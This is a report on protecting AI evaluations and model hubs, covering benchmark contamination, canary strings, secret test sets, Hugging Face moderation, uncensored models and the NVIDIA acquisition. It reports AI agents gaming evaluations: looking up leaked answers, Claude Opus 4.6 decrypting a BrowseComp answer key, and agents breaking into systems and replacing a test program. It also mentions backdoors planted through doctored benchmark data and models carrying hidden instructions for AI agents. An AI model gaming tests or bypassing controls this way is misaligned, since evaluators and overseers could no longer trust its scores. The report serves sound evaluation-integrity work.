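Developers can search their training data for test questions and remove them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search against 208 benchmarks. The highest match rate in any part of the data was only 0.026% of documents, but the method can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

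A small share of the data can match many benchmark questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used a language model to help judge likely matches, including paraphrases. The 20,671 samples it removed were about 0.09% of the data searched, but they matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

Publishing answers doesn't always inflate scores. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that did not, and models tended to do worse on the first group. Those challenges may have been harder, so the result doesn't rule out leakage, but any benefit from it was too small to show in the scores.

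None of these measurements covers tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Such a test often has no secret answer to leak, because the right response is to refuse. But if a developer trains a model to refuse the exact prompts in the test, the model may score well while still answering similar requests, so leakage would make it look safer than it is. In a test of dangerous knowledge, leaked answers would instead make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is a less worrying mistake.

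Researchers already use public safety prompts to build defences. *Chain of Risk* (2026) develops one using prompts from seven sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. It tests the defence on 2,000 held-out prompts and on separate datasets, which is good practice. But a later comparison of defences on HarmBench would favour this one, because it was developed with HarmBench prompts.

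*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a prompt-injection detector, asserts that public prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of any modern detector built on a language model. This is a plausible assumption, but the paper does not measure it.

### When a model looks up the answers

A model with web access can find the answers during a test, even if it never saw them in training. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, the agents found a copy with answers on Hugging Face. In one case, an agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found.

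Blocking Hugging Face reduced accuracy by about 15% on the affected questions and by roughly half a point on the whole test. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages at the time, so the problem depended on the search tool. Han and colleagues also found signs that other websites leaked answers.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined leaks beyond Hugging Face, using six medical benchmarks. The study's main agent found answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark. Newer benchmarks leaked much less.

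The study's headline claim is that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 20.8% on those where its searches found no benchmark-related pages, which matches that figure. But its searches found a full answer for only three of the 149 questions, and the two sets of questions may not be equally hard, so leaked answers probably raised its score on that test by less than 4 points.

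Anthropic has corrected its own published scores for this reason. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic improved its checks and found 11 questions that a group of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got five right. The score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. A similar correction lowered the score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 86.81% to 86.57%.

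### How well do the protections work?

Gated repositories keep out ordinary web crawlers, but they can't stop an approved user from sharing the files. Han and colleagues found that the copy of Humanity's Last Exam that leaked answers was an open one uploaded by a third party. Gating also makes a test harder to use and doesn't protect files from someone who breaks into the hub, as agents did in July 2026.

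**Marker strings**, also known as canary strings, are long random codes that authors put in their test files. A developer can search training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it has probably trained on a document containing it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, introduced the idea in 2022, and many later benchmarks reused its marker string.

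*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reliably reproduces the BIG-bench canary string. A follow-up, *reasons to care about canary strings*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and several older models reproduce it too. This doesn't prove that the models were trained on the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions.

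In comments on the follow-up, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that Google filters out text containing benchmark questions, with or without the marker. This catches copies that have lost their marker, but it can miss related material, such as discussions that don't quote a question. Developers could filter for both markers and questions. Markers take authors almost no effort to add, but they prevent leakage only if developers filter out marked text.

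**Encrypting answers** stops crawlers from collecting them as readable text. But legitimate users need a way to decrypt them, and a capable agent may find it too. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. Encryption also makes a test slightly harder to inspect.

**Private test sets** offer more protection. An organisation keeps the questions, runs the test itself and publishes only the scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, takes this approach, with a public leaderboard and a few sample questions. It acknowledges that keeping the other questions private makes the results harder to reproduce. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, so the developer could keep them.

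Even a perfectly kept secret solves only part of the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways that information about the answers can reach a model:

- The test questions are in its training data.
- The documents that the authors used to write the questions are in its training data.
- The model learned about an event that the test asks it to predict.
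- The questions are new, but they follow a pattern that the model has practised many times.
- The model finds the answers during the test.

A private test set reliably prevents only the first of the five issues. Angulo and colleagues also checked 41 documents that report or discuss evaluations, and none addressed all five. The people who coded the documents often disagreed about which issues applied, so the study's more detailed percentages are rough.

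Hidden scoring rules can also leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output on 9 of 63 tasks included scoring rules it had not been given, compared with one task for the older Kimi K3. A language model counted these cases, so some may be wrong, but the difference is large.

Another option is to keep writing new questions. LiveBrowseComp uses facts from the last 90 days. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that models scored 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, although people found the two tests about equally hard. Some of the gap may come from general knowledge the models had learned, not from leaked questions. New questions are expensive to write, and replacing old ones makes it harder to compare scores over time.

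### Should safety tests be open or secret?

Openness lets outsiders find mistakes. Because the benchmark code was public, Chu and colleagues could discover that half of it needed repairs or didn't run. If a test is secret, outsiders have to trust the people who run it.

FrontierMath is a mathematics test with hidden questions from the research group Epoch AI. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding of the test only after OpenAI had announced its score. An internal review later found errors in some of the questions, and Epoch AI updated them. Because the questions were hidden, outsiders would have had little chance of finding those errors.

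Secrecy keeps a test valid for longer. Another reason to keep safety tests secret is that some of their contents are harmful. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 model responses in a JailbreakBench repository, 940 of them from successful attacks. These included phishing instructions, and the repository had no warning or access control. Only 6% of the 31 benchmarks gave any guidance on responsible use in their repositories. Researchers can check a scoring method without unrestricted access to such material, so restricting access seems reasonable.

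A compromise is to publish the scoring code and some of the prompts and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the public prompts, it has probably trained on them. But detecting this requires a large test. Splitting the 500 prompts in the earlier example into two halves would raise the standard error for each half from 0.9 to 1.2 points. The two failure rates would then have to differ by about 3.5 points, nearly the model's whole failure rate, before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

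A large private portion is probably worth the extra effort for tests that help decide whether a company releases a model. An organisation that neither makes the model nor depends on its developer for money should run that portion. For ordinary research benchmarks, openness is usually more valuable, because many people need to check and reuse them. Authors can publish the private prompts once they stop using them, so that outsiders can check those too.

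### Has anyone tampered with a safety benchmark?

No public evidence shows that anyone has deliberately altered a safety benchmark on a hub. In the July 2026 incident, agents replaced a trusted test program inside OpenAI's own systems, not on a hub. Wu and colleagues showed in laboratory experiments with small models that doctored benchmark data could both raise a model's score and plant a backdoor in it.

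The lack of known cases of tampering is only moderately reassuring, since so few users record revisions. But a developer who wants a better score on a public test has little need to tamper with it, because training on the questions is easier and leaves no trace on the hub. Tampering would make more sense for someone who wanted to discredit a test or make another developer's model look worse.

Researchers could check for tampering fairly easily by listing every change to the most popular safety datasets since they were published and asking the maintainers to explain any that altered a prompt or label.

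## Who decides what a hub hosts, removes and ranks?

A dataset's maintainers can withdraw it, and Hugging Face can disable it or leave it online but make it harder to find. NVIDIA may soon own Hugging Face. These powers can stop a researcher from repeating a study just as an attack could, though using them doesn't require breaking into anything.

### Who holds which power

| Power | Who decides | What it means for a researcher |
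|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a repository | Its owner | Scripts fetch different files, or fail |
| Gating a repository | Its owner | Access depends on accepting terms or getting approval |
| Writing the content policy | Hugging Face | A permitted model can become a forbidden one |
| Disabling a repository or closing an account | Hugging Face | Files disappear, sometimes all of a group's files at once |
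| Verifying an organisation | Hugging Face | A badge helps users tell a real company from an imitation |
| Ordering search results and the trending list | Hugging Face | Some models get noticed and tried, and others don't |

Hugging Face sets out its main rules in a Content Policy. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, has a version dated 10 April 2025. Under that version, changes take effect ten days after Hugging Face posts them, and a safety study can easily last longer than that.

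Hugging Face's policy bans malicious code, attempts to gain unauthorised access, and manipulation of the hub's own metrics, as ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* records. The company also reserves the right to act against content outside its listed categories if developments in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. That is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but uploaders can't tell from the policy alone what the company might remove.

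The order of the trending list matters because it leads people to models they had not planned to download, which is how the fake privacy filter gained attention in May 2026. Hugging Face's policy also allows it to remove content from rankings as a penalty. A demoted repository still works for anyone who already has its address, so its owner might not notice for some time.

### How moderation works, and how to appeal

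Anyone can report a repository on Hugging Face for an ethical or legal problem, or because it doesn't work. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion, while reports about comments go to the company's moderators. Outsiders can follow individual complaints in the public discussions, but these don't provide a complete list of what the company has removed and why.

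In one of these discussions, *Illegal or restricted content*, the Hugging Face employee no-mad tells the owner of a Space that its picture gallery broke the rules. The company had acted on a private report. The owner could still open and edit the page, and could have it restored by removing the offending pictures or adding safeguards, then replying to the comment. The procedure is mild and fairly clear, though one example isn't enough to establish how typical it is.

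The company can go as far as closing the account. ConductAtlas points out that the policy doesn't guarantee advance notice, define how serious a violation must be before the company closes an account, or set a deadline for answering complaints. If a research group waits a month for an answer, its benchmark could be unavailable for download that whole time.

According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face users can appeal by email. If they are still unhappy, they can take the dispute to an independent settlement body certified under EU law, and the company promises to take part in good faith. ConductAtlas also describes a separate process for copyright complaints, in which Hugging Face checks the notice, disables the file if the notice is valid, and tells the uploader, who can challenge the decision. GitHub also lets users appeal, including when its staff decide to take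 no action.

These procedures matter only if Hugging Face enforces its rules, and the best evidence on enforcement comes from sexual deepfakes. The company's policy forbids sexual images of people who have not consented. *Unmoderated by Design*, published in July 2026 by the European non-profit AI Forensics, audited Hugging Face Spaces that edit images. Seven of nine highly ranked Spaces edited an image of a clothed woman to undress her when asked. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked users' requests or the images they uploaded.

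The audit found that the developers of just 3% of the tools had added their own checks. It didn't count the Spaces that Hugging Face had reviewed, so it doesn't support the conclusion in The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* that the company enforces its policy on just 3% of the tools. The result for the top-ranked Spaces is stronger evidence of weak enforcement, because moderators had the most reason to look at those.

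The audit led Senator Margaret Hassan to write to Hugging Face on 30 July. In the letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, she asks what review Spaces go through before they become public and how many the company has removed. She cites press reports that Hugging Face acknowledged a gap in some developers' safeguards but considered it technically impossible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform.

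Hugging Face therefore depends heavily on other people to report problems. Its spokesperson told Transformer (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*) that staff also look for violations themselves, and encouraged the journalists to report any they knew of. Relying on reports probably works better for popular and shocking content than for a safety dataset with a few dozen users, where an unannounced change to the labels wouldn't offend anyone.

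### When datasets, models and services disappear

A file's author or the platform can remove the file, or the owner of a service can close the whole service. Researchers have different options in each case.

LAION, a German non-profit, took its own dataset LAION-5B offline after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that it included over 1,000 links to confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The dataset is a list of more than five billion image links. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 suspect links with the help of child-protection organisations.

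That is about one link in 2.5 million, so the missing images would make almost no difference to a model trained on the new list. The eight-month gap probably harmed repeatability more, because new users had no official copy while more of the linked images disappeared or changed. A private copy usually protects well against a withdrawal, but here it would have preserved the links to illegal images. LAION's release let people with old copies find and delete those links.

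Runway, a company that makes video and image generators, deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. The model was one of the most widely used image generators, and safety researchers had used it in many experiments. Runway emptied its account and left a note saying it no longer maintained a Hugging Face account, but did not explain why. Scripts that used the model's old address stopped working.

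After Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face, a community account soon republished it, since other people had copies and the licence allowed sharing. Anyone who switched to the new address had to trust a different uploader or check the files against a previously recorded hash. Hugging Face had no obvious reason to stop Runway, since owners can normally delete what they uploaded. A hub could make popular repositories harder to delete, but authors would then find it harder to withdraw something dangerous, as LAION needed to do.

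In July 2025, Meta closed Papers with Code, a site it owned that linked research papers to their code and kept thousands of leaderboards. Many researchers used the leaderboards to find the best result on a benchmark. The people who had entered the results had broken no rule and had no way to appeal. Hugging Face launched a page of trending papers as a partial replacement, which moved another part of the field's record-keeping to that company.

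Platforms also remove files under outside pressure, as happened to the MATH test set after a copyright notice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Removals from a single hub can therefore erase an obscure test set that only one person uploaded, yet leave a harmful model available elsewhere because many people want it.

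### The dispute over uncensored models

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". These labels mean that someone has removed the model's refusals. The labelled models made up about 0.2% of all models on the hub. Uploaders choose the labels, so the count misses altered models without one, and it may include several repackaged copies of the same model.

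Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it removed a model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks, an altered version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3. But in November the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, behind a form that asks users to accept conditions. Other accounts offered models that they also described as built for attacks. The company didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one.

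The difference may lie in how the uploader described the model's purpose. If so, an uploader can easily get around the rule by deleting the word "offensive" from a model's name without changing what the model does. The rule would also discourage accurate descriptions, which help users.

Hugging Face's general principles don't settle the matter either. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes a policy built around consent, both to what users see and to how the hub's content represents people. That principle gives a clear answer about a sexual deepfake of a real person, but much less guidance on a text model that will explain how to attack a web browser to anyone who asks. For hard cases, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the competing concerns in each context, with discussion inside the company and with users, which is hard to do for 6,500 models.

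**The case for removal** rests on how capable open models have become. Stokel-Walker cites a test by Anthropic in September in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. After Anthropic's researchers removed its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, warned that such abilities are now available to anyone, whatever their intentions. (CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so it has an interest in the subject.)

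Skilled criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts this but distinguishes doing it privately from offering the result to everybody. The argument is strongest for very large models, because altering one takes knowledge and expensive hardware, and a ready-made copy spares the user from needing either.

**The case for keeping models with their refusals removed** starts with the many harmless reasons for wanting one. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". Refusals can also delay defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found when they investigated the July break-in, although the open model they switched to had not been altered.

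To estimate what a criminal could do with an open model, safety researchers have to test it without its refusals, as Anthropic did. They also need unsafe models to check whether a benchmark or classifier can detect unsafe behaviour, as Gautam and colleagues did with SimpleAudit. Large laboratories can make their own, but then each tests a slightly different model. A shared copy with a fixed hash makes results easier to compare and lets small groups take part.

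Andrew Arditi, who helped discover in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals controls refusal, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." A ban would push people towards sites with fewer checks. But all five malicious models that Malspark found in November 2026 posed as uncensored ones, so the present arrangement isn't safe for researchers either.

GitHub prohibits content that directly supports active attacks and had no other legitimate use before the abuse began. A model hub with a similar rule would keep nearly all uncensored models. The rule suits code that demonstrates a single flaw, because that code is much less useful to attackers once people install the fix. But a capable model can help with attacks on flaws nobody has found yet.

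Gating looks like the best compromise for the most capable altered models. Hugging Face could require users to get approval before downloading them, either from the uploader or from Hugging Face itself, and leave smaller models open. Researchers would keep access, and casual misuse would become harder. Approved users could still share the files, so gating would slow the spread without stopping it. Hugging Face would also have to choose which models to gate based on their measured ability instead of the repository's name, and somebody would have to pay for the testing.

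### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion would fund shares meant to keep employees from leaving. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Until then Hugging Face remains a separate company.

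NVIDIA makes most of the chips that people use to train and run AI models, so the obvious fear is that it will favour its own hardware. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether executives keep their word, lists four promises:

- Hugging Face will stay an open platform for the whole field.
- People can keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose.
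- The platform will keep supporting other companies' chips.
- Nobody will need NVIDIA's computing hardware to use the platform.

The first three are in NVIDIA's filing with the US financial regulator. Inside the Suits attributes the fourth only to the personal account of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. But Huang also made that promise in the company's blog announcement, so NVIDIA can't easily dismiss it as a private remark. It still carries less weight than the filing, because companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors in filings.

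The filing's promise of "supporting" rival chips doesn't necessarily mean treating them equally. For example, a model for an AMD chip could remain available while the website recommends an NVIDIA version first. Inside the Suits proposes checking, a year after completion, whether people can upload, download and run a model built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms.

The promises omit matters that are more important for safety research. None covers how Hugging Face will rank models, handle appeals or keep old revisions available, and none has an end date. They also don't limit NVIDIA's access to private repositories and gated test sets, even though NVIDIA develops models itself. Huang describes it as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. After the sale, a company whose models undergo safety tests would own the site that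 stores many of those tests.

NVIDIA would have a conflict of interest, even though there is no sign that it plans to read hidden test questions or push its own models up the rankings. Researchers would have no way to check whether it did either. NVIDIA could reduce the conflict by letting an outside auditor inspect the ranking rules and the records of who opened private test sets.

Ownership by a chipmaker is also less of a change than it seems. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all took part in Hugging Face's last funding round, and NVIDIA had invested earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). But none of these investors controlled the company before the acquisition.

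Researchers could gain from the deal too. Huang promises to improve the platform's reliability and safety, and after the July break-in Hugging Face could clearly use more security staff and better-separated systems. Someone also has to pay for a free service that stores millions of large files. An owner with NVIDIA's income is less likely to close it suddenly for lack of money, though Meta had plenty of money when it closed Papers with Code.

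Government policy could matter more than NVIDIA's intentions. NVIDIA has warned investors that restrictions on open models or on models from China are a risk to its business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). If the United States restricted Chinese models, an American hub might have to remove them, whoever owned it. Those models could include Alibaba's Qwen family, which supplied every target model in SimpleAudit's central comparison.

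The US Justice Department is asking questions about the deal. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), Reuters reported on 28 October, citing two unnamed people, that officials wanted to know whether NVIDIA would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. The department declined to comment. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not those questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

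The inquiry may not lead to a lawsuit, and the department could let the deal go ahead or ask for conditions. Because competition law deals with harm to rivals and customers, a condition about equal treatment of chips seems more likely than one about keeping safety datasets available. Equal treatment in search results might satisfy both concerns.

Huang, who had made one of the promises, held no post at NVIDIA for almost three weeks, though nothing came of his absence. He resigned on 11 November, and the company gave no reason in its filing. Two days later, Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had reaffirmed its commitment to open-source AI. NVIDIA's board then reinstated Huang, and he returned on 1 December. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027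 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the timetable had not changed and that the deal still needed regulators' approval.

### What European law requires of a hub

Three EU laws bear on model hubs, and lawmakers wrote none of them mainly with hubs in mind.

**The Digital Services Act** applies most directly. It covers companies that store and share other people's content. A host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it knows, and governments can't require it to monitor everything. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal content and give uploaders reasons when they remove something. Platforms that show content to the public, apart from small companies, must also handle complaints, publish regular reports on their moderation and explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The duty to explain recommendations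 probably covers Hugging Face's trending list.

In comments on the Act's transparency reports, Hugging Face says it hosts models and datasets and also provides social features. It therefore looks much like the platforms the Act was meant for.

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). These services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society. Hugging Face has about 18 million registered users worldwide, which suggests that it is below that threshold. But the law also counts visitors without an account, so the number of registered users isn't enough to tell.

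It is also unclear when a model counts as illegal content. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, call AI systems one of the hardest problems in platform regulation because a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it is legal, but a set of weights contains no picture to inspect, and the same weights may produce legal images for one user and illegal ones for another.

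The AI Act puts most of its duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. Hugging Face has a developer's duties for models it makes itself, but its role for other people's models is less certain. The Act also places some duties on "distributors", which make a system available in the EU without having developed or imported it. That could describe a hub, but the Act exempts many free and open-source systems, and lawyers can argue about whether a free download page is part of a commercial activity.

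Spaces are harder to classify than downloads because Hugging Face may run the app on its own computers. A Space can involve Hugging Face, the person who built the page and the developer of the model it uses. Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain which of them is responsible for preventing misuse, and European regulators need the same answer. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission was examining the AI Forensics findings in July. The Commission pointed to the Digital Services Act and parts of the AI Act that took effect on 2 August.

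**The Cyber Resilience Act** sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively using and send a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin in December 2027. According to the Act's preamble, hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market, so Hugging Face probably isn't responsible under this law for every flawed file users upload.

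The Act treats commercial software more strictly than free software that an organisation merely supports, and Hugging Face gives its own Transformers library away but sells services around it. Whether model weights count as software is also uncertain, because the Act defines software in terms of computer code. Pickle files include instructions, unlike safetensors files, but it would be odd if a model's legal status depended on its file format.

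None of the three laws requires a hub or an uploader to keep a research file online. If Hugging Face disables a group's benchmark, the group can demand reasons and appeal, but researchers have no similar right to get back a benchmark that its uploader deletes, even if hundreds of papers depend on it.

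## Would spreading files over more hosts make safety research more secure?

No law makes a hub keep a research file online, so researchers who want to be sure of having it need a copy elsewhere. Using more hosts usually makes public files more secure, because a dataset with copies in several places is harder to lose and users can compare the copies to check whether somebody has altered one. It usually makes secret test sets less secure, since each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal them. Hosts also often fail together, so the benefits of adding more are smaller than they would be if each host failed independently.

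### The case for one big hub

There are good security arguments for keeping everything on one site. A scanner costs about the same to develop whether it checks ten thousand files or ten million, so a large hub can afford much better security than a small one. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploads and hired forensic specialists after the July break-in, while a university server with one part-time administrator would have neither.

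A smaller or less specialised host may also check less. Digregorio and colleagues found that Kaggle does not publicly document any malware or pickle scanning for the models its users upload. It relies mainly on isolating its online notebooks, which protects people who run a model there but not people who download it. (Kaggle may scan files without saying so.)

Removing files is also simpler when they are all on one host. When JFrog reported the AI agent's 13 repositories in November 2026, Hugging Face disabled them all the same day. If the agent had used five hosts, JFrog would have had to find the files on each and persuade five teams to act. Even if each team independently had a 90% chance of acting within a day, the chance of all five doing so would be only 59%.

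Huang's promise that NVIDIA will make the platform safer fits this argument, since a rich owner can pay for a bigger security team, which benefits all the hub's users at once.

The weakness of a shared hub is that all its users also depend on the same checks. The scanners missed the fake Qwen2 model in March 2026, so they protected none of the hub's users from it.

### The case for spreading out

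People who argue for more hosts mostly worry about who controls the main one. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI apps, warns that relying on a single platform concentrates risk and suggests ModelScope as one of several fallbacks.

A government order could also reach everything on a single hub. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, lists measures under discussion in the United States, including trade restrictions on foreign developers and rules that would make American hosts liable for security breaches, and argues that together they would amount to a ban on foreign open models. Liability alone might have the same effect, since a host might delete a model rather than risk being sued over it. The effect would be large, since Hugging Face attributes 41% of its downloads over the past year to models developed in China, according to China Economic Net's *China's Open-Source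 AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation* (2026).

In *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, a June 2026 discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user predicts that any attempt to take down Hugging Face would produce a decentralised replacement. Another likes the idea but calls it "a real can of worms". A third urges people to back up the models they depend on, and repeats a report that Microsoft had withdrawn one of its own models from both Hugging Face and GitHub. If that report is right, using two hosts didn't keep the model available, because Microsoft controlled both copies. A file stays available after its owner withdraws it only if someone else has a copy.

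Spreading would also make attackers work harder to find test material, which the agents in July looked for on the most obvious site.

### What happened to package registries

Package registries, the sites from which programmers download ready-made code, have faced this choice for decades.

In March 2016 a developer deleted more than 250 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, after a dispute over a name. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines of code that added characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, often without their owners' knowledge, and could no longer be built. npm restored the package within hours and later made it harder for authors to delete packages that other people use. The case supports arguments both for and against spreading files over more hosts, because relying on one registry let one person's deletion disrupt thousands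 of projects but also let npm protect everyone by changing a single rule.

In a similar attack in September 2025, somebody tricked an npm author into giving up their login details and added malicious code to 18 packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. npm removed the bad versions within hours. If the packages had been spread over a hundred small registries, the attacker could hardly have reached so many people, but the cleanup would have taken longer.

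Volunteers around the world run hundreds of servers with copies of the software for Debian, a free operating system. Users don't have to trust the volunteers, because Debian signs a list of file hashes and each user's computer checks its downloads against that list. A dishonest volunteer can refuse to supply a file or supply an old one, but can't easily pass off an altered file as genuine.

The Go programming language has a mirror, run by Google, that keeps copies of packages even if their authors delete them. A public log of hashes ensures that everyone gets the same copy. In 2025 the security company Socket reported that this mirror had offered a malicious imitation of a popular database package for more than three years. The hashes matched throughout because the first copy was already malicious. The attacker had replaced the version on GitHub with a harmless one, so anyone who inspected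 the code there would have found nothing wrong.

The best arrangement for public AI files seems to be Debian's, in which many hosts store the files and one signed list records what they should contain. The usual download software doesn't check model signatures automatically, so a network of model mirrors would currently depend on users to check them.

### A calculation with three hosts

Suppose a laboratory will need a file in a year, and that by then each host has a 5% chance of having lost it, a 5% chance of having leaked it, and a 5% chance of offering an altered version. These figures are invented. Suppose also that hosts fail independently, so a failure at one doesn't make a failure at another more likely.

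With copies on three hosts, a public file becomes unreachable only if all three lose it. The chance of that is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which is 400 times lower than with one host.

A secret test set is exposed if any host leaks it. If three hosts each have an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, nearly three times the risk with one host.

For altered files, the result depends on whether users compare copies. Someone who downloads from only one host still has a 5% chance of getting a bad file. If users accept only a version that at least two of the three hosts provide, an attacker has to alter two copies. The chance that at least two copies are bad is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The risk of accepting a bad file is even lower, because the altered copies would also have to match.

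However, the voting rule makes files harder to get. If two hosts lose the file, the remaining copy can't be checked against another, so the chance that a user can't get a usable file rises from 0.0125% to 0.7%. A user with a trusted hash needs only one good copy, so printing a hash in the paper is more useful and less expensive than relying on a vote among mirrors.

Voting also requires the copies to be byte-for-byte identical. Düzgün, who ran the Malspark scan, has published a tool that rebuilds GGUF files to remove hidden material without changing the weights. A rebuilt file could be safer than the original, but its hash would differ, so a simple comparison would treat it as a bad copy. It would do the same to any model that one host offers in a different format or level of compression.

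Spreading can also mean putting different files on different hosts, without copying any. If researchers divided their secret test sets evenly among three hosts, each set would still have a 5% chance of leaking. The chance that at least some sets would leak would rise to 14.3%, but the chance that all would leak would fall to 0.0125%. The field would probably be better off, since researchers could rely on the remaining sets while they replaced the leaked ones.

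A team that wants backups of a secret test can encrypt the file before copying it. A thief who gets an encrypted copy learns almost nothing without the key. The team then has one short key to protect, though losing the key would make every backup useless.

### Why hosts fail together

The calculation changes a lot if some failures affect every host. Suppose each host still has a 5% chance of failing, made up of a 1% chance of an event that takes down all three at once and about a 4% chance of failing independently.

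| Outcome | One host | Three independent hosts | Three hosts with a 1% shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public file unreachable everywhere | 5% | 0.0125% | 1.0% |
| Secret test set leaks somewhere | 5% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Most copies altered | 5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Three hosts now make losing a file only about five times less likely, rather than 400 times. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared event, so a fourth or fifth host would hardly help. The risk of a leak barely falls. A team choosing a second host should therefore look for one that differs from the first, even if it is a little less reliable.

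Mirrors that update automatically can copy a failure from the main hub. If an attacker alters a dataset there and two mirrors copy it within the hour, all three hosts have the bad version. Even if a third mirror updates weekly and still has the original, anyone who compares the four copies and trusts the majority will pick the altered one. Mirrors that wait a few days before copying a change, or keep every old version, are more useful for catching tampering.

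Attackers can also use several hosts, as the autumn's cryptominers did with Hugging Face and ModelScope. The malicious model that was still on Ollama on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled it, was one of those with hidden instructions for AI agents, not one of the two that carried a Windows program. It was posted under the same account name on both sites, so the attacker probably uploaded both copies. KIberblick found that the two files' hashes matched. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) still listed the Ollama copy on 2 December, and there was no public report by then that Ollama had removed it.

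Some apparent copies are on the same host as the original. Longpre and colleagues' lists of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face include one repository labelled a mirror and another labelled an archive of Stable Diffusion 1.5. An archive like that helps if the original owner deletes the model, as Runway did, but not if the whole hub goes down.

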